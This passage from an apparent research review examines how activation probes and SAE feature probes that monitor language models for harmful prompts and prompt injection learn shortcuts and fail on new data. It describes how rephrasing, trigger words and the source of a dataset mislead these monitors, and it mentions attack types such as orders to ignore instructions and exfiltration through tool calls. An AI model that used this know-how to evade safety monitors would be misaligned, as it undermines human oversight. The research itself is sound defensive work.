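Neither dictionary size nor the kind of shift separates the favourable results from the unfavourable ones. For example, a change of language appears in one of the clearest favourable results and in two of the unfavourable ones.

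The number of tokens used fits the results somewhat better, because the feature probes in the two clearest wins used every token. But Tillman and Mossing's feature probe also used every token, while the raw probe used only the last one. The feature probe usually won on familiar data, but under some shifts it did worse than a raw probe that had matched it on familiar data. Using more tokens can therefore raise a feature probe's score without making it more robust.

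The two studies with the clearest advantage also used SAEs trained on matched data. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on mostly biology text, and Goodfire used English and Japanese. Most of the unfavourable results came from ready-made SAEs or SAEs trained on general text and chat. But two studies are too few to establish a rule, and the advantage Fomin found on Gemma came from a ready-made SAE.

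Fomin's three rows are the best evidence that something outside these columns affects the result. The datasets, the kind of classifier and the test were the same, but the result reversed between models. The language model, its SAE and the chosen layer all changed together, and a badly placed threshold may have lowered the raw probe's accuracy on Gemma. A developer therefore can't safely use a result on one model to predict which probe will transfer better on another.

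## Do dictionary features learn the same shortcuts, and can they expose them?

Feature probes learn shortcuts from their training data, as raw probes do, and the available experiments don't show that they learn fewer. Their advantage is that a person can inspect the features a probe relies on and notice when one has nothing to do with harm. This has helped researchers find flaws in their datasets, but deleting those features has usually done little to improve the probe on new data.

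### What do raw probes learn from malicious prompts?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each raw probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using the last token's activation in the final layer. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections but did badly on prompts from other collections. Across seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections caught at most 31% of the requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. One probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench requests.

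This test is harsh because each training set had only one source of harmful prompts. The researchers also reported accuracy instead of AUROC, so badly placed thresholds may have caused some of the misses.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues compared them with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counted single words or sequences of two or three words. On the original collections, it was between 84% and 100% accurate, usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone therefore almost separates these collections, so a probe can score well on them without a concept of harm. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

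A more direct experiment kept the phrasing of harmful prompts but removed the harm. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the edited prompts, changing their phrasing but not their meaning, most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the percentage of these harmless prompts flagged by probes whose harmless training data came from Alpaca.

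| Model | Original source | Dangerous terms replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, the structure and phrasing typical of the harmful collections. There are two reasons for caution. They told GPT-4o to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a language model might treat as a misspelling and still represent the original meaning. They also paraphrased only harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the probes would have caught a paraphrased harmful one.

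The probes also relied on trigger words. The XSTest dataset includes harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Using an earlier layer, or a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, did not solve the problem.

The training data probably caused much of this failure. They contained no harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful ones, so a probe could fit them without separating style from intent. Smith and colleagues included harmless tasks built from harmful-looking text in their training data, and their raw probe scored 0.999 on shifted prompts. The models and test data differ, but the contrast suggests that a raw probe can learn more than phrasing when its training data require it.

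Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were at least 96.5% accurate, which the researchers take as evidence that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they asked only about prompts from the original collections, where phrasing and vocabulary also indicate whether a prompt is harmful. They did not ask about the edited prompts or XSTest.

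*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests whether asking the model to classify a prompt produces better activations for a probe, as in Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing. The instruction made probes transfer better between datasets. It still helped when the model was only told to choose between labels such as A and B, with no mention of any kind of attack, so attack vocabulary in the instruction can't explain the gain. The paper does not claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself, because the instruction is also a pattern of the kind Wang and colleagues warn about.

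### Features make a prompt's source easy to recognise

Wang and colleagues did not test feature probes, but Fomin looked for shortcuts in both features and raw activations. The 18-dataset benchmark is well suited to this because 11 of its 17 test groups contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source of those prompts is enough to label them correctly. A classifier given only each prompt's group, and always choosing the more common label in that group, would be right about 90% of the time (calculated from the group sizes and label shares Fomin reports).

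Fomin trained logistic regression to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Accuracy was 96.6% with SAE features from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, 86.4% with raw activations from the same layer, and 89.1% with raw activations from the final layer, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

The SAE features make information about a prompt's source easier for a linear classifier to use, partly by giving it 32 times as many inputs. They can't add to that information, because the SAE computes them from the raw activations at layer 27. Researchers originally hoped an SAE would make concepts such as weapons and fraud easier to use in this way, but it evidently does the same for email headers, code and other signs of where a prompt came from.

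### Which features depend on a single dataset?

A feature probe could in principle ignore these signs. To check whether it does, Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn and compared the weights. The retention score of feature j is

r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i ÷ w_j with all datasets)

A feature scores near 1 if it keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing, and near 0 if almost all of its weight depends on one dataset. If the weight changes sign, the ratio is negative and Fomin sets it to 0. Features that score below 0.5 count as shortcuts.

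The example below uses invented weights for three features. Positive weights count towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "harmless".

| Feature | All datasets | Without Enron | Without LLMail | Without Mosscap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to ignore instructions | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Passwords | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Email headers | −1.5 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −1.5 | 0 |

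The first feature keeps at least 1.6/2.0, or 80%, of its weight, so it counts as stable. The password feature keeps only 0.6/3.0, or 20%, when the password-extraction prompts in Mosscap are missing. The email feature counts towards "harmless" only because of the ordinary emails in Enron. Without them, most remaining emails are attacks from LLMail, so the feature's weight becomes positive.

Fomin calculated the score for the 50 features with the largest weights. Of these, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, 14% of the top 50 count as shortcuts at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. The shares also depend on how many features the analysis includes. At a cut-off of 0.5, the share on Llama is 25% for the top 20 features and 43% for the top 200.

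You can't reliably identify a shortcut by comparing how often a feature fires on malicious and harmless prompts. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they would have looked like useful features for detecting attacks. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset. Conversely, 13 of the 36 stable features did not fire much more often on malicious prompts.

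A low retention score doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. In the invented example, a request for a password may be a genuine sign of an attack, but if only one dataset contains such attacks, the feature loses its weight when that dataset is left out. Weights can also move between features that usually fire together without changing the probe's decisions much.

A high score also doesn't prove that a feature represents harm. If AdvBench and HarmBench share a style of phrasing, a feature for that style can keep its weight when either dataset is left out. Features for the instructional patterns that Wang and colleagues describe could pass Fomin's test this way.

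Fomin did not calculate retention scores for raw probes, whose individual weights have no clear meaning, so these shares don't show whether feature probes rely on shortcuts more or less than raw probes do. Both kinds can rely on the same shortcut. Bricken and colleagues found that the academic-formatting feature their feature probe relied on also corresponded to a weakness in their raw probe.

### Finding flaws in the training data

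A developer can find a shortcut that has its own feature by looking at which features best separate the two classes. Smith and colleagues did this with an early version of their training set, and one of the best features seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that every harmful example was an instruction, while the harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions. They also found smaller formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting of the two sources consistent.

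The same mismatch could have contributed to the poor transfer that Wang and colleagues saw. ForbiddenQuestions, one of their harmful training sets, consists of questions, while HarmBench consists of instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions may have learned to associate questions with harm, which would make HarmBench's requests look harmless. Inspecting the features would be a quick way to check this.

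Cleaning the data should help any classifier trained on it. Smith and colleagues say their raw probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and transferred less well without the cleaning, although they did not report a comparison. The flaw is in the text, so a developer can find it using a small open model with a published SAE before training a probe on a larger model, which doesn't need an SAE of its own.

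Kantamneni and colleagues used features to find similar flaws in datasets, then showed that simpler methods could find them too. One of their datasets contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It could separate them because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

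To see whether a raw probe would have revealed this, they ran one on about 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Most were punctuation, which points to the same flaw. This method doesn't need an SAE.

The punctuation feature also shows the danger of relying on automatic labels. Its label described it as responding to statistical data and measurements, so a developer who read only the label might have noticed a problem but would have looked for the wrong cause. The researchers found the problem by examining the text on which the feature fired.

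Features can reveal wrong labels as well as shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found a feature that seemed to detect bad grammar, although the dataset labelled many of the sentences it fired on as grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them. A raw probe had also marked many mislabelled sentences as ungrammatical.

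The single feature and the raw probe had about the same accuracy across all the sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature agreed with the language models more often than the probe did, but a classifier that fits the dataset's labels less closely will tend to do better where those labels are wrong.

An SAE still makes it easier to see what a probe has learned. A feature probe lists its patterns separately, whereas a raw probe combines them into one score, so the strongest pattern can hide the others. Websites already offer examples of the text that activates each feature in popular open models. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the missing questions using only raw probes, unless they had read the data by hand. However, they think they could plausibly have found the flaws without an SAE, given more time.

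### Why does removing shortcut features do so little?

Several attempts to delete shortcut features after identifying them have produced small gains or none.

When Kantamneni and colleagues kept only the feature a language model ranked as most relevant, performance improved slightly on two tasks. On a third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the paper's text gives an AUROC increase of 0.077. This is almost certainly an error, because they conclude from this result that the task needs all eight features, and they describe the pruning as a failure in the appendix. The AUROC most likely fell by 0.077, which would mean the language model had discarded useful features.

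Bricken and colleagues removed the academic-formatting feature and retrained their probe. The new probe did worse on most of the synthetic test sets because the shortcut was valid in much of the synthetic data. Disappointingly, it did about the same on prompts written by people.

Removing shortcut features had equally small effects in Fomin's experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the 14 shortcut features lowered average AUROC from 0.867 to 0.866 on the left-out datasets that contain both classes. One dataset improved by 2.8 points and another got worse by 2.4. On Gemma-3-27B, removing the 22 shortcut features raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points.

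One likely reason is redundancy. Suppose three features respond to an email's subject line, greeting and signature, and all three fire on every email. Each has a weight of 1, so together they add 3 to the score. If the developer deletes one, the other two still add 2, which is often enough to leave the verdict unchanged. If the developer then retrains the probe, the remaining weights can rise to 1.5 each and restore the full 3. Fomin's benchmark probably has many such groups of features because its sources are so easy to recognise, and Fomin removed only shortcuts that ranked among the top 50 of the 131,072 features on Llama.

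The removed features may also have carried some true signal, like the password feature in the invented example. Shortcuts common to several datasets have high retention scores, so they stay in the probe. Deleting misleading features also can't fix failures that shortcuts didn't cause, such as missing a new kind of attack because no remaining feature responds to it.

These problems help explain why removal worked much better for Marks and colleagues, who had only one known shortcut to remove, gender. A developer with 18 datasets faces many small differences between sources and doesn't know which will matter after deployment.

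Fomin also tried six ways to reduce dependence on particular datasets without using SAE features. The table shows the change in overall performance on left-out datasets, in percentage points, with the Gemma result for comparison.

| Method | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Train the network so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.75 |
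| Give small datasets as much total weight as large ones | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 |
| Use a milder version of the same weighting | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features | Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the 8.4-point gap in AUROC between ordinary cross-validation and left-out datasets on Llama. The first method was also unstable. It produced large gains on some datasets and losses on others, and Fomin found no settings that worked reliably.

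The best clue to what is going wrong comes from Fomin's attempt to remove dataset information from the raw activations. Fomin found the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's dataset, deleted each activation's component along them, and trained the attack probe on the rest. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 21.4 points, but accuracy on InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect.

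The directions that identify the source therefore seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks. Consistent with this, 9.2% of the attack probe's weight vector lay within the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Some overlap is expected when datasets contain different kinds of attack. For example, a tool call containing an instruction to send someone's search history to a stranger is typical of InjecAgent, but it is also evidence of an attack. Methods that erase every sign of the source will erase some of that evidence.

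Changing the data avoids part of this problem. If a developer adds questions to the harmful examples until questions are equally common in both classes, question marks no longer predict the label, and neither does any feature or direction that tracks them, including redundant ones that nobody has found. The developer must still know what to balance, and inspecting features can help with that. But none of these studies measured how much SAE-guided data repair improves transfer, so its expected advantage over deleting features is untested.

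### Can features explain a raw probe's decisions?

If raw probes detect attacks better and features are easier to interpret, a monitor could use both. Rahman proposes a design called InterpGuard that has two stages:

1. A raw probe scores every prompt and decides which ones to flag.
2. For flagged prompts only, an SAE computes the features, and the system lists the most active ones with their labels.

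The raw probe reached an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. For 98% of harmful prompts, the ten most active features included concepts related to safety. The SAE doesn't affect which prompts get flagged, so the explanations don't reduce accuracy, and it adds little computation if flagged prompts are rare.

The 98% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to harmless prompts. A reviewer needs to tell true alarms from false ones, and a harmless question about killing a Python process might also activate a feature for violence. If nearly all false alarms come with safety concepts too, the list won't help the reviewer dismiss them and may make them look more convincing.

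A bigger problem is that the most active features need not be the reason the raw probe flagged the prompt. The SAE splits an activation into feature directions, a constant and a remainder that it fails to reconstruct, so the raw probe's score splits in the same way:

score = Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·e + constant

Here z_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction in the decoder, w is the raw probe's weight vector and e is the remainder. A feature contributes a lot only if it is active and its direction matches the probe's weights.

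Suppose a weapons feature has a strength of 5 but a match of only 0.1 with the probe's weights, so it adds 0.5 to the score. A formatting feature has a strength of 1 and a match of 3, so it adds 3. The remainder adds 2, for a total of 5.5. A list ordered by strength would put weapons first, and the reviewer would see a sensible explanation for a decision that came mostly from a formatting shortcut.

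A developer could instead rank features by z_i (w·d_i), which is specific to the raw probe. This leaves unexplained the part of the probe's score that the features don't reconstruct, and that part may matter a great deal. If Rahman is right that SAEs discard safety signal, the features can't describe the signal that makes the raw probe better.

One way to test an explanation is to subtract a listed feature from the activation and see whether the raw probe's score falls. Rahman reports no such test on the project page. Until someone runs one, the listed concepts are best treated as a description of the prompt, which may help sort alarms, rather than as the cause of the probe's score.

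Fomin explains a feature probe's decisions instead, so the explanation and the decision use the same inputs. Fomin multiplies each feature's ordinary contribution by its retention score:

adjusted contribution = z_j × w_j × r_j

If a prompt activates both features from the earlier example at a strength of 1, the password feature ordinarily contributes 3.0 and the feature for ignoring instructions contributes 2.0. The adjustment reduces these contributions to 0.6 and 1.6, so the feature for ignoring instructions then ranks first.

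In a test on 1,000 prompts, the adjustment changed which features appeared in the top 20 for 98.1% of the prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. Multiplying by the retention score necessarily favors features with high retention, so this result is not independent evidence that the explanations are better. Fomin leaves it to future work to test whether people find them more useful.

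The adjustment also makes the explanation less faithful to the decision. The probe still uses the password feature at its full weight, and in the example that feature is the main reason for the score. A reviewer who sees only the adjusted list could wrongly conclude that the probe relied on stable evidence. Someone checking a monitor for shortcuts needs the unadjusted contributions, with the retention scores beside them as a warning.
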